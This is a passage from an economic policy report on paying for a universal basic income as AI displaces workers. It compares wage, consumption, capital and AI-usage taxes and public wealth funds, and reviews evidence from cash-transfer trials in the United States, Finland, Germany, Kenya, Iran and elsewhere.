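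The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, studied this kind of swap in *Basic Income as a Policy Option* (2017). Dividing what several European countries already spent on working-age benefits equally among everyone produced payments far below the poverty line. People who relied on the old benefits were among the main losers. *Universal Basic Income in the United States and Advanced Countries* (2019), by Hilary Hoynes and Jesse Rothstein, reached a similar conclusion for the United States. Compared with existing programs, a UBI would send more of the money to childless adults without disabilities, and more to middle-income households than to poor ones. A UBI large enough to leave poor families better off would be extremely expensive.

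In *Universal Basic Income: A Dynamic Assessment* (2024), Diego Daruich and Raquel Fernández modeled the effects of a UBI on several generations of families. Many older adults gained, but later generations lost, partly because higher taxes led families to save less and invest less in their children's skills. That result depends on skills still raising people's earnings, which may not be true if machines take over most work.

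A more serious objection for displaced workers is that a UBI would pay those who lose the most income the same as everyone else. A software developer who had earned $130,000 a year would recover 9% of their former pay. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, a laid-off analyst and an electrician whose pay had just risen would receive the same $1,000 a month, although the electrician would pay more in levy. The UBI would cost slightly more than the 9% of GDP needed to maintain cognitive workers' incomes, but it would spread the money over everyone.

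Defenders reply that a UBI is meant to be an income floor, and that the state has no duty to protect a $130,000 lifestyle permanently. That argument is weak for the first months after a layoff, so a UBI seems to need some form of earnings-related insurance alongside it.

### Taxing an economy with less wage income

More than four-fifths of federal revenue comes from income and payroll taxes, and most of that from wages. If AI moves income from workers to the owners of capital, the government would lose revenue as more people needed help. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) calculate that a tax on wages can raise at most a share s/(1 + εs) of output, where s is labor's share of national income and ε measures how strongly people cut their work when taxes rise.

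If ε is 0.5, which is only an illustration, wage taxes could raise at most 46% of output when labor's share is 60%, and 37% when it is 45%, as in the extreme scenario. If labor's share fell to 10%, the limit would be 9.5%, not quite enough for a UBI that cost a tenth of GDP, and reaching it would take a tax rate of about 95%. Korinek and Lockwood add that output would probably be far higher in such an economy, so wage taxes might raise as many dollars as before. A government whose payments stayed fixed in dollars might therefore cover them with wage taxes, but one that wanted to share the growth would need another source of revenue.

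The problem could appear well before wages collapse. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the European Union, where taxes on labor are higher than taxes on capital. In its main scenario, automation makes the economy 12% larger, but the budget deficit still grows by almost 1% of value added, nearly all because income shifts to more lightly taxed capital. The increase is more than three times as large in Slovakia and Greece, where the gap between the two tax rates is wide, as in Luxembourg and the Netherlands. The deficit would shrink by 1.5 points if governments held public services at today's level, but voters usually want more of them as they get richer. The model has no unemployment and assumes that cash benefits grow with GDP, so a wave of layoffs would make the deficit larger than it estimates.

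The next table gives the tax rates, on top of existing taxes, that would cover the gross cost of paying $1,000 a month. In the second column, today's economy changes as it does in the extreme scenario, with GDP 32.4% larger and labor's share down to 45.2%. In the third, the payment also rises in line with GDP.

| Tax on | Today | After the shift | After the shift, with a UBI that grows with GDP |
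|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 17% | 17% | 22% |
| Consumption | 15% | 11% | 15% |
| Capital income | 25% | 14% | 18% |

These estimates are low because they assume that the tax reaches every dollar and that nobody changes their behavior. Real taxes miss a good deal, such as the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. Still, the other two taxes raise money from the extra output, unlike a wage tax.

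Korinek and Lockwood favor consumption taxes for the period when labor matters less but people still do most of the consuming. Anyone who spends pays a consumption tax, whether the money came from wages, dividends or an inheritance. The tax also doesn't penalize saving, because spending next year is taxed at the same rate as spending now. A 15% consumption tax is equivalent to a 13% tax on wages combined with a one-time 13% tax on existing wealth.

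Most poor people would still gain from a UBI combined with a consumption tax, though such taxes are usually criticized for falling hardest on the poor, who spend most of what they have. At a 15% rate, someone would have to spend more than $80,000 a year to pay more in tax than the $12,000 they received. But people who lose their jobs would still pay this tax, unlike the income levy. A displaced worker living on the payment alone would pay 15% more for everything, so $12,000 would buy what about $10,400 bought before. Consumption might also fall as a share of GDP as income moves to rich people, who save more of it, and the rate would then have to rise.

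The federal government would have to build such a tax from scratch, since only states and localities have general sales taxes, but that need not rule it out. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, compares the coming change in taxation to earlier ones that also followed major shifts in the economy, such as the modern income tax and the spread of value-added taxes.

### Taxing profits and capital gains

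*Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested paying for a UBI with taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax. This is attractive because the money would come from those who gain most, but economists worry that these taxes would discourage investment.

Korinek and Lockwood separate two parts of a profit. If investors need a return of 8% to build a data center and it earns 20%, the first 8 points are the normal return and the other 12 are a rent, meaning income beyond what was needed to get the data center built. A tax on the rent would not have stopped anyone from building it, but a tax on the normal return would have stopped some projects and later reduced wages and tax revenue. The two are hard to tell apart, since a return of 20% may be the reward for a risk that could have ended in a total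 loss. Some economists, including Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez, would tax capital income, including the normal return. Korinek and Lockwood accept a tax on the normal return as a second-best choice where evasion or administrative problems limit the consumption tax.

One weakness of a capital gains tax is that owners pay it only when they sell, and many of the richest seldom sell. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that taxes on profits would not change a firm's reasons to automate, so such taxes would raise money without slowing layoffs.

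Profits can also leave the country. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) compares a country that is home to the AI companies with one, such as Britain, that pays foreign firms to use their models. In the second case, much of the gain goes abroad as license fees. Corporate taxes, robot taxes and levies on computing largely miss these fees, and only a tax where the money is earned or crosses the border collects much. In the simulation, a government that promises a UBI on too small a tax base ends up with debt that grows without limit. The United States is home to most of the leading AI companies, so its problem is mainly how to share the gains among its residents, while a European UBI would be harder to fund.

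### Levies on the use of AI

Several American proposals in 2026 would tax AI. Wossnig lists the investor Mark Cuban's proposal to charge per token, the small unit of text in which AI companies measure use. Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, wanted a "Token Tax" to pay for a worker fund. Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo proposed a 10% surcharge, with the proceeds going only to displaced workers. Amodei proposed a 3% levy on revenue from models, and Senator Elizabeth Warren suggested taxing the energy that data centers use.

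None of these levies would come close to funding a UBI. To raise $3.2 trillion a year at 3%, AI companies would need annual sales of $108 trillion, more than three times American GDP. The 10% surcharge would need sales equal to all of GDP. But the levies could pay for narrower support, such as the $700 million a year that Mittal and Manning proposed for workers displaced by automation. A 3% levy would raise that from about $23 billion in sales, which the industry could easily reach.

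Opponents say tokens are a bad thing to tax. In a reply to Cuban that Wossnig summarizes, Dave Friedman points out that companies write the software that counts tokens and could change it to count fewer. The price per token has fallen about two-hundredfold a year, so a fixed charge would soon be either far too high or too low to matter. A tax on American providers would also favor foreign ones. A tax set as a percentage of sales would avoid the first two problems, but it would avoid the third only if it also applied to foreign companies that sell to Americans.

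Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens only when the final user is a consumer, as a value-added tax does, and exempt business use. They argue that taxes on business inputs distort how firms produce things and leave less to share out. An employer who replaces its clerks with an AI model would therefore pay no token tax on it. People who want that employer to bear the cost, or who want to slow the replacement, would need a different tax.

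Researchers also disagree about how long AI companies' profits will last. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, argue that software is much cheaper to copy than chips and robots, so once AI can do all the thinking, hardware becomes the scarce factor and its owners eventually receive nearly all income. A token tax then reduces inequality for a while, perhaps by more than a general capital tax, but later raises almost nothing. Wossnig assumes instead that the profits last. In that model, the owners of AI models keep collecting about an eighth of national output, and their share could reach a quarter or more if a few firms come to dominate. The steep fall in token prices supports Growiec and colleagues, but prices could stop falling once only two or three sellers were left. A government unsure which view is right could tax rents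 wherever they appear instead of taxing a single product.

### How the funding changes the effect

Growiec and colleagues compare the main proposals in one framework. They conclude that an equal payment does not reduce inequality by itself, and that its effect depends on the tax that funds it. This is partly because they measure inequality by the absolute spread of incomes. Paying $12,000 each to someone with $20,000 and someone with $200,000 leaves the gap between them at $180,000, but the richer person's income falls from ten times the poorer person's to under seven times. The payment still matters to someone with no wage, whoever funds it.

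The comparison by Growiec and colleagues is more useful for choosing a tax. A UBI funded by a tax on capital reduces inequality in every scenario. Funding it with a consumption tax reduces inequality less, because that tax takes from both wages and capital. Taxes on land and energy are hard to avoid, since land can't move abroad, but natural resources account for less than 5% of income. Growiec and colleagues give no amounts because they leave out how people and markets would respond.

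They also warn that a UBI fixed in dollars would become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy. If GDP rose by 32.4% and the payment stayed at $1,000 a month, the cost would drop from about 10% of GDP to under 8%. Capital owners would have a reason to lobby for keeping the payment fixed. Linking it to capital income would prevent this decline, but a later Congress could repeal the link.

### Public wealth funds

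Another way to give people a share in capital is for the state to own some of it. Alaska has put part of its oil revenue into a fund since the 1970s and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The fund is worth more than $100,000 per resident, and the dividend for all of 2025 was $1,000, the amount the proposed UBI would pay each month. The state also spends some of the fund's earnings on public services. A national fund of the same size per person would hold more than $34 trillion, more than a year's GDP. To pay every adult $12,000 a year from a 4% return, it would need about $81 trillion.

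In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a national fund and robot taxes (The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026)). AI companies would provide some of the starting money, the fund would invest across the AI economy, and citizens would receive the returns directly (Fortune, 2026). That summer, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reported that the company had offered between 1% and 5% of its shares, so that taxpayers would not have to contribute. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) noted that no legal mechanism existed for giving shares to the public, though the Trump administration had already taken stakes in companies such as Intel.

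The sums are small for now. At OpenAI's $850 billion valuation, a 5% stake is worth $42.5 billion, or about $157 for each adult if the government sold it and shared out the money once. If the government kept the stake, a 4% yearly return would give each adult about $6.30 a year. A 50% stake would give each adult about $63 a year. OpenAI would have to become many times more valuable, or many more companies would have to join, before the dividend replaced a noticeable part of anyone's wage.

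Korinek and Lockwood describe a public fund that owns company shares as a kind of insurance. If AI disappoints, the fund earns little, but most people still have their jobs. If AI takes over much of the work, the shares gain value while wage-tax revenue falls relative to output. The fund also doesn't discourage investment if companies give up the shares willingly or the government pays a fair price for them. The government has to buy early, though, because the shares will be expensive once everyone can see that AI has replaced most workers.

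A government that owns part of an AI company also has to regulate it, and Abdullahi (2026) raises this conflict in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. If strict safety rules or an antitrust case lowered the share price, every citizen's dividend would fall too. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that this may be part of the appeal for the companies, which might be looking for protection from regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. A fund that held shares across the whole economy would reduce this conflict. It would also pay out if the gains from AI went to the firms that use it instead of those that build it.

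A related idea, universal basic capital, gives each person the shares themselves. Growiec and colleagues rate it at least as highly as a UBI funded by capital taxes, because it changes who owns the capital and automatically grows as the capital does. They add that people must not be able to sell their shares. Otherwise, displaced workers who were behind on rent would be among the first to sell, and ownership would soon be concentrated again.

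A fund could also split its money between payments to everyone and extra payments to people who lost their jobs. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fund with a universal dividend and separate earnings insurance for displaced workers. Part of the money would come from a levy on the value that machines add. Setting the levy would require firms to record how much of each task's value came from people and how much from AI. That seems harder than deciding whether imports caused a layoff, which Trade Adjustment Assistance struggled to do for sixty years.

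### When wages fall too far

The case for a UBI is weaker today than it would be in a future with little paid work, and Korinek and Juelfs defend a UBI only for that future. They say that under present conditions, programs that target people in need do more good per dollar than a UBI. They want those programs to drop their work requirements, and they argue that unconditional support can raise wages, because people who are less desperate turn down the worst jobs and employers have to offer more.

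Korinek and Juelfs argue that machines could limit future wages. If a machine can do a clerk's job for $15,000 a year, no employer has a reason to pay a clerk much more. Displaced clerks can move to work that machines do badly, as workers have done for two centuries. But if machines could do every job, and each for less than a person needs to live on, nobody could survive on wages alone. No private insurance covers this risk, and savings would not last long, since the typical American family's wealth was about two years of its income in the 2019 survey they cite. People would need another source of income, which Korinek and Juelfs think could be either a UBI or widely shared ownership of capital.

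The same change weakens the case for targeting payments by need. Paying $12,000 a year to the neediest tenth of adults would cost about $320 billion, a tenth of the cost of a UBI. If four-fifths of adults needed the money, it would cost $2.6 trillion, and the state would have to check everyone's circumstances to exclude the other fifth. Those people would mostly live on capital income, which is harder to verify than a wage.

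Korinek and Juelfs oppose work requirements even then. They acknowledge that job loss harms people's health and families, but retirement tends to make people happier, so the harm may come partly from how society treats the unemployed. Forcing people into jobs that machines do better would take up their time and produce little.

Nobody knows whether wages will fall that far. Growiec and colleagues find that if some essential tasks still need people, workers move into those tasks and wages there hold up. Korinek and Juelfs expect some "nostalgic" jobs to survive because customers want a person to do them. In the extreme scenario for 2030, pay rises outside office work, so a displaced analyst who could become an electrician would need help changing jobs more than a lifelong payment.

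The size of the payment would matter more if wages did fall that far, because few people would have anything to add to it. A UBI of $12,000 a year is below the poverty level for one person, which is $15,650 in the rules for 2026 health credits. If the payment grew with GDP in the extreme scenario, it would be worth about $15,900, slightly above that level.

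## What trials of unconditional cash have found

Trials of unconditional cash partly test whether people would keep working as much if they received a universal basic income (UBI). In the most reliable trials, researchers choose at random who gets the money, so any later difference between recipients and the comparison group must come from the money or from chance. Nearly all of these trials paid a guaranteed income to people on low incomes, and none of the large ones was designed to study automation. But they show how people use regular cash, how many stop working, and whether the money helps them find better jobs.

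### The negative income tax experiments

Between 1968 and 1982 the US government ran four experiments with a negative income tax: in New Jersey and Pennsylvania; rural Iowa and North Carolina; Gary, Indiana; and Seattle and Denver. More than 8,000 low-income families took part. Some received payments, usually for three years, and the rest served as a comparison group. The payment to a family with no earnings ranged from half the poverty level to well above it, and it shrank by 30 to 80 cents for every dollar the family earned.

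Recipients worked somewhat less. In 1985 the economist Philip Robins combined the results of the four experiments and found that husbands cut their work by the equivalent of about two full-time weeks a year, and wives and single mothers by about three.

A negative income tax can reduce work in two ways. People with more money can afford to work less, which economists call the income effect. The payment also shrinks as earnings rise, so people gain less from each hour of work, which is called the substitution effect. If the payment shrinks by 50 cents for each dollar earned, a job at $10 an hour adds only $5 an hour to income. A cash payment with no means test has only the income effect, but the tax that funds a UBI adds a substitution effect. The old negative income tax experiments are therefore closer than most modern trials to a UBI with its tax included, at least for people poor enough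 to gain from it.

The data from the negative income tax experiments are poor by modern standards. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) lists errors in the random assignment, uneven dropout and systematic misreporting of income. Families lost part of their payment when they reported earnings, so some of the apparent fall in work may have been underreporting. The Seattle and Denver researchers also claimed that the payments broke up marriages, but Glen Cain and Douglas Wissoker disputed this in a 1990 reanalysis.

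### Finland's payments to unemployed people

Finland ran the only large trial in which every participant was unemployed. From January 2017 it paid 2,000 people €560 a month for two years, as described in *Universal Basic Income* (2019), an overview of such schemes. The government chose them at random from people aged 25 to 58 who received the basic unemployment benefit.

The €560 was about the same as the benefit it replaced, so most recipients were no richer. But they kept the money if they found a job, and they no longer had to look for one to receive it. *Removing Welfare Traps* (Jouko Verho, Kari Hämäläinen and Ohto Kanninen, 2022) compared them with about 173,000 people who stayed on the ordinary benefit. Recipients who took a full-time job would lose a smaller share of their wage to taxes and reduced benefits than people on the ordinary benefit, by 23 percentage points. On a job paying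 €2,000 a month, that left them €460 a month better off.

Even so, the number of days people worked did not measurably change in the first year. In the second year, recipients worked about six days more than the comparison group, but by then the government had introduced penalties for inactive jobseekers on the ordinary benefit, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the cash. In a survey, recipients also reported greater satisfaction with life, at 7.3 out of 10 against 6.8, but fewer than a third of them and only about a fifth of the comparison group responded.

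Finland's trial let unemployed people keep the payment if they took a job and did not require them to look for one. Few stopped looking for work because of it, as critics had expected, or took jobs because of it, as supporters had expected, probably because many had been out of work for a long time and money was not their main obstacle. The trial left out Finns with a steady job history, who usually draw a higher, earnings-related benefit from an unemployment fund, so it provides little evidence about how a clerk or programmer who has just lost a good job would respond.

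### $1,000 a month in Texas and Illinois

The largest recent American trial ran from November 2020 to October 2023 in parts of Texas and Illinois. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund, organized the research. Two local charities paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month and another 2,000 people $50 a month, which gave the second group a reason to keep answering surveys. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had household incomes of no more than three times the poverty level. Their households averaged three members and $29,900 in income, and 58% of participants had a job at the start.

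The organizers tried to keep the payments from causing people to lose other support. They excluded anyone in subsidized housing or on disability benefits, and Illinois passed a law protecting participants' food stamps, childcare help and Medicaid. Texas protected only Medicaid and energy assistance.

According to the January 2026 revision of the paper by Vivalt and colleagues, recipients were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job than the comparison group. They worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week, or 1.7 fewer full-time weeks a year. The estimated fall in employment was 6.6 points using state payroll records alone and 2.3 using surveys alone, and the researchers prefer the figure that combines them. Payroll records leave out gig work, but the surveys showed no sign that recipients had switched to it.

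Recipients' own income, excluding the payments, fell by about $1,800 a year, or 5.4%. Their partners cut their working hours by about as much as recipients did. For each dollar the charities paid, the household earned about 28 cents less.

Recipients mostly used the freed time for leisure, though supporters of cash often hope people will use it for training or looking after children. Time diaries that recipients kept on a phone app showed no increase in childcare. People in their twenties seemed to get a little more education, but the difference was too small to be sure of. Recipients had more ideas for businesses and took more financial risks, but they were not clearly more likely to start a business. The businesses they started were small, such as printing T-shirts or putting a vending machine in an apartment block.

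The results on job searches are the most relevant to displaced workers. Spells without work typically lasted 7.8 months in the comparison group and 0.8 months longer among recipients. Recipients were more likely to apply for jobs but sent fewer applications, and the jobs they got were no better. Their hourly pay was 13 cents lower, and the data rule out a gain of more than 58 cents. The researchers found no improvement in benefits, schedules, treatment by managers or any of the many other aspects of work they asked about. Austrian severance pay likewise gave people time to search but did not lead to better jobs. The delay in Texas and Illinois was shorter than studies of unemployment insurance would predict, perhaps because unemployment benefits stop when a person takes a job and these payments did not.

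Surveys recorded about $341 a month of extra spending, mostly on everyday goods and services, with smaller increases for items such as cars, education and health care. But people tend to forget purchases in surveys, and recipients saved little on balance, so the true increase was probably closer to two-thirds of the payment. Recipients therefore likely had little of the money left when the payments ended.

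Recipients had less stress and better well-being and food security in the first year, but these gains shrank in the second year and were gone by the third. A one-year trial would have missed this decline. In a separate paper on health, Sarah Miller and the same team found that recipients went to hospital more often and spent about $20 a month more on medical care, with no measurable improvement in physical health.

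In a later paper, *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics*, the same team (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026) found little change in who made decisions or did the housework. Some signs of violence between partners became less common, especially for women, but such reports were rare and most of the differences could be due to chance. Unlike the Seattle and Denver researchers, the team found no overall effect on marriage or divorce. Recipients also came to value work more and to think worse of people who don't work. Vivalt and colleagues suggest this may have made some reluctant to admit in surveys that they had stopped working.

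The effects differed between groups, though the researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory. Employment and earnings fell more in Texas than in Illinois. Texas had faster job growth, lower living costs and less public support, and any of these could explain the gap. Both also fell more among people in their twenties and among those above the poverty level. People with a bachelor's degree barely cut back on work, which is encouraging for workers displaced from graduate jobs, but only a fifth of participants had a degree.

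Recipients looked harder for work in the final year of payments. After the payments ended, the difference in employment between recipients and the control group was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Three years of cash does not seem to have caused many people to stop working permanently.

### Germany's trial and why its results on work differ

The charity Mein Grundeinkommen began a similar trial in Germany in spring 2021, and more than two million people applied. Around 140,000 private donors paid for 122 people to receive €1,200 a month for three years, according to *Basic Income Pilot Project*, a page by DIW Berlin, the economic research institute that helped to run the trial. The main analysis compares 107 recipients with 1,580 people who got no payment. Participants were aged 21 to 40, lived alone at the start and had net incomes of €1,100 to €2,600 a month. The trial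 excluded people who were long-term unemployed.

*Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) used social security records to follow recipients' jobs and found almost no change in the share who worked. This became the trial's best-known result, and people often compare it with the American one. The table shows both, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. These are the ranges of true effects that are reasonably compatible with the data.

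| | Texas and Illinois | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 1,000 | 107 |
| In work at the start | 58% | 94% |
| Change in share with a job | −4.1 points (−7.4 to −0.8) | −0.3 points (−5.2 to +4.6) |
| Change in weekly hours | −1.3 (−2.5 to −0.1) | −1.3 (−3.3 to +0.6) |

The two trials' results differ less than they seem to. The German trial was small, so its interval includes a fall in employment of five percentage points, which is larger than the American estimate. If the true effect were the same in both countries, chance would produce a gap this wide about one time in five. A fall of around three points would fit both trials' data. The estimates for hours are the same, although the German data are also consistent with no change.

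The drop in hours took a different form, however. In Germany the share of time that recipients spent in full-time work fell by about 5 points and part-time work rose by 3. In the United States most of the reduction came from people who left their main job or stayed out of work for longer. There are several likely reasons for this:

- Nearly all the Germans had jobs when the trial began. More than four in ten of the Americans did not, and cash can lengthen a job search only for someone who is searching.
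- Many low-paid American jobs have fixed hours. Of the participants with a job, 44% said they would prefer to work more or fewer hours, and someone who wanted fewer may have had to quit. German law lets most employees of firms with more than 15 staff ask for shorter hours, and the employer needs a good reason to refuse.
- The Germans lived alone when they joined, so most had no partner's wage to fall back on if they quit.

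Neither trial tested these explanations directly. The last one is the most speculative, since a third of the German participants were living with someone by the end of the payments.

When recipients work less, the government also collects less tax. German recipients paid about €94 a month less in taxes and social insurance contributions, roughly 8% of the €1,200 payment. That estimate is uncertain too, but even the upper end of its range is less than a fifth of the payment.

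German recipients did not move to better jobs either. They sent fewer job applications than the comparison group and were, if anything, a little more likely to stay with their employer. About 3% more of them were in training or education, but this difference could be due to chance.

The two countries' results differ much more on mental health. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports an improvement of 0.31 standard deviations in Germany, enough to take an average person past about 62% of the comparison group. The American team can rule out a gain of more than 0.03 standard deviations. The German improvement lasted throughout the three years, and nearly all of it remained 18 months after the last payment.

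Recipients in Germany saved about a third of the money and gave 7 to 8% to other people or to charity. They slept longer and spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends. Bohmann and colleagues think it matters that each German recipient controlled the whole payment, whereas an American payment went into a household of three on average. They also point to Germany's nearly universal health insurance and stronger safety net. An American who must pay a sudden hospital bill may never come to feel secure.

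Another possible explanation is that the German comparison group became unhappier because its members had applied for a well-publicized trial of basic income and knew they had missed out. Bohmann and colleagues ran further analyses and consider this unlikely. The Americans had answered an offer of "$50 or more" a month, so those who got $50 had less reason to be disappointed.

Keeping their jobs may also have helped the Germans, because work provides company and a routine as well as pay. A displaced worker on a UBI would have the cash without the job. Some of the German team also studied a trial in Marienthal, Austria, that offered long-term unemployed people a guaranteed job. *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) discusses the two policies together. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that the Austrian trial gave participants more income, security and social contact, and a stronger sense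 of purpose. The German trial can't show whether cash would have done the same for the Austrian participants.

### Smaller American pilots

Dozens of American cities and charities have run pilots, most of them smaller and shorter. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026), a review for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, counted at least 122 between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. In the 30 that assigned people at random and published results on employment, recipients were on average 0.8 percentage points more likely to work than the comparison group, but the average effect was negative in the four trials with at least 500 recipients.

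Large trials deserve more weight than small ones. In a pilot that pays 100 people, a few unexpected job losses or new jobs can change the measured employment rate by several percentage points. Small pilots also tend to lose track of a larger share of participants, and those who stay in touch may be the ones who are doing well.

Supporters read the same evidence more favorably. *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a review of over 40 pilots by the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for guaranteed income, reports that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60% of programs. The review combines randomized trials with weaker studies and participants' own accounts. Many pilots ran while the economy was recovering from the pandemic, when people without payments were also finding jobs, so a rise in work among recipients shows little about the effect of the payments unless it is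 compared with the change in a similar group that didn't receive them.

The better small trials mostly found little change in work. Chelsea, Massachusetts, paid 1,067 people up to $400 a month for nine months, with no significant effect on employment or hours worked. Baby's First Years, which pays 400 new mothers $333 a month, found no significant effect on their employment. In Compton, California, where 695 households received about $450 a month for two years, income from other sources fell moderately. All three trials paid less than half as much as the OpenResearch trial, and $400 a month is far too little to live on without work.

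### Payments to whole populations

A trial that pays a few hundred people cannot change a local economy. If everyone in a place receives money, shops sell more and may hire more staff, prices may rise, and employers may have to offer better pay to attract workers. Studying these effects requires payments that reach whole towns or countries.

Almost every Alaskan receives the state's yearly dividend. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose labor markets had behaved like Alaska's before the dividend. Alaska's employment rate was no lower than in the comparison states, while part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Some people probably cut their hours, but others spent their dividends in local businesses, which then needed more staff. In an earlier version of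 the paper, employment held up better in businesses that sell locally than in those that sell elsewhere, which supports this explanation.

The dividend, however, was only $1,606 in 2019, or $134 a month, which is too little to live on. The money also came from oil, not a new tax on Alaskans. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina has made larger payments to its members from its casino profits, about $4,000 a year at first. A 2010 study by Randall Akee and colleagues found that parents did not work less and that children from the poorest families stayed in education for about a year longer.

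By contrast, people worked less during a Canadian experiment in the 1970s, which offered a negative income tax to all residents of Dauphin, Manitoba, who qualified. *Basic Income in a Small Town*, by David Calnitsky and Jonathan Latner (2017), estimates that labor force participation fell by 11.3 percentage points. It attributes almost 30% of the fall to living in a community where everyone could claim, perhaps because not working became more acceptable when neighbors did the same. If so, trials that pay scattered individuals understate how much less people would work under a UBI. The sample was small, and the payment, unlike a UBI, shrank as people earned more. Evelyn Forget, who studied the town's health records, found that residents' hospital admissions fell by 8.5% relative to those of similar people elsewhere.

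Iran made the largest payments relative to income. At the end of 2010 the government cut its subsidies on fuel and bread, which raised their prices steeply, and paid each person a fixed monthly sum in compensation. The payments averaged 29% of median household income. Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei (2018), in *Cash Transfers and Labor Supply*, followed the same households over time and found no fall in hours or in the share of people working. Women and self-employed men worked slightly more, possibly because some used the money to expand a business.

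Unlike dividends from oil or casinos, Iran's payments had a cost that residents could feel. Anyone who bought fuel or bread helped to pay for them, much as people would under a consumption tax. The government never raised the payment in line with prices, and inflation wiped out most of its value within a decade. Growiec and colleagues warned that any UBI fixed in dollars would lose value in this way. *Universal Basic Income* argues that the payments did not raise people's purchasing power even at the start, because the government did not use the extra revenue to import more goods. A UBI paid from AI's gains would be less exposed to this problem if the machines also produced more things to buy.

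The charity GiveDirectly is running the longest trial, in rural Kenya, where it pays about 23,000 people in 195 villages and compares them with 100 villages that get nothing. Every adult in a paid village receives the money, but the timing differs:

| Villages | Payment to each adult |
|---|---|
| 44 | About $22.50 a month for 12 years |
| 80 | About $22.50 a month for 2 years |
| 71 | About $500 at once |
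| 100 | None |

Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues reported the results after about two years in *Universal Basic Income: Short-Term Results from a Long-Term Experiment in Kenya* (2023). People in the paid villages worked as much as before, but many moved from working for others to working for themselves. New shops and other small businesses opened, and their revenues rose. The first two groups of villages had received the same amount by then, but those promised 12 years of payments started more businesses than those whose payments were about to end. Many joined savings clubs in which members take turns receiving the whole pot, which let them turn monthly payments into the lump sum needed to start a business.

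An earlier GiveDirectly program in Kenya gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,000 poor households. Dennis Egger and colleagues (2022) estimated that each dollar raised local economic activity by about $2.50, and neighbors who received nothing also benefited. Prices hardly rose, partly because local businesses had unused capacity. The money came from donors abroad, though. A UBI funded by taxes within the same economy would provide a much smaller boost, because the taxes would take as much from some people as the UBI gave to others.

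When the pandemic reached Kenya in 2020, incomes in the long-term trial's villages fell suddenly. In the villages without payments, 68% of households reported going hungry in the previous month. The figure was 5 to 11 percentage points lower in the villages that received payments. But recipients who had opened businesses with the money still lost much of the income from them.

### The AI Dividend

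One program, the AI Dividend, pays people who lost work to AI. It began sending money in late March 2026, and by May it was paying nearly 50 people up to $1,000 a month, according to *Tech Organizers Are Piloting a Basic Income Program for AI Job Losses* (2026). Payments last a year. Two nonprofits, the AI Commons Project and What We Will (an advocacy group for tech workers), run the program with the Fund for Guaranteed Income. Participants can also get training, mentoring and project work, but the organizers describe the money as "no-strings".

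The AI Commons Project assesses and accepts applicants on a rolling basis. Kaitlin Cort, a software engineer and one of the organizers, told the journalist Brian Merchant that the program also covers call-center workers, copywriters, journalists, artists and people who label data for AI systems. Many of the first recipients were low-income tech workers, including some whom no firm had hired and others who had been out of work for more than a year. Cort had been teaching programming to students who could not find jobs. Some did find work, but Moneywise reports that she described it as "demeaning", and it involved little real engineering.

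The program reaches new graduates and long-term jobseekers, who often get neither severance nor unemployment insurance. The organizers were also working with about 270 people Oracle had laid off.

Money is the main limit. The organizers started with $300,000, which pays for 25 people at $1,000 a month for a year, or 50 people for six months. They planned to distribute $3 million in 2026 and press the large AI companies to contribute. Even $3 million would support only 250 people for a year, a tiny fraction of the job cuts that employers blamed on AI in 2026.

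The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN, 2026) objected to press reports that called the scheme a basic income. The scheme is a guaranteed income because it pays only a selected group. Its administrators also have to decide whose problems AI caused, and a similar question about cause delayed Trade Adjustment Assistance. A small charity can use its judgment, but a government program would have to defend its decisions on appeal.

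The AI Dividend has not yet produced results that could settle questions about the effects of cash. Staff pick the recipients, so there is no randomly chosen group to compare them with. Even with such a group, 50 recipients would be too few to detect effects as small as those in the larger trials, which were 4 percentage points or less. If half the recipients had found work after a year, the margin of error on that share would be about 14 points in either direction.

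### How far the results apply to automation

Most participants in the trials had never held the kind of job that AI threatens. In Texas and Illinois, their own income averaged about $21,000 a year, so the $12,000 payment was more than half of it. For a displaced worker who had earned $80,000, the same payment would replace 15%. That worker would be under more pressure to find work than the trial's recipients were, which suggests a smaller effect on job searches. But the effect could also be larger, since Vivalt and colleagues note that among American lottery winners, people with higher incomes cut back their work by more. The OpenResearch and German trials also enrolled nobody over 40, and the Norwegian evidence on severance suggests that older workers may respond more strongly.

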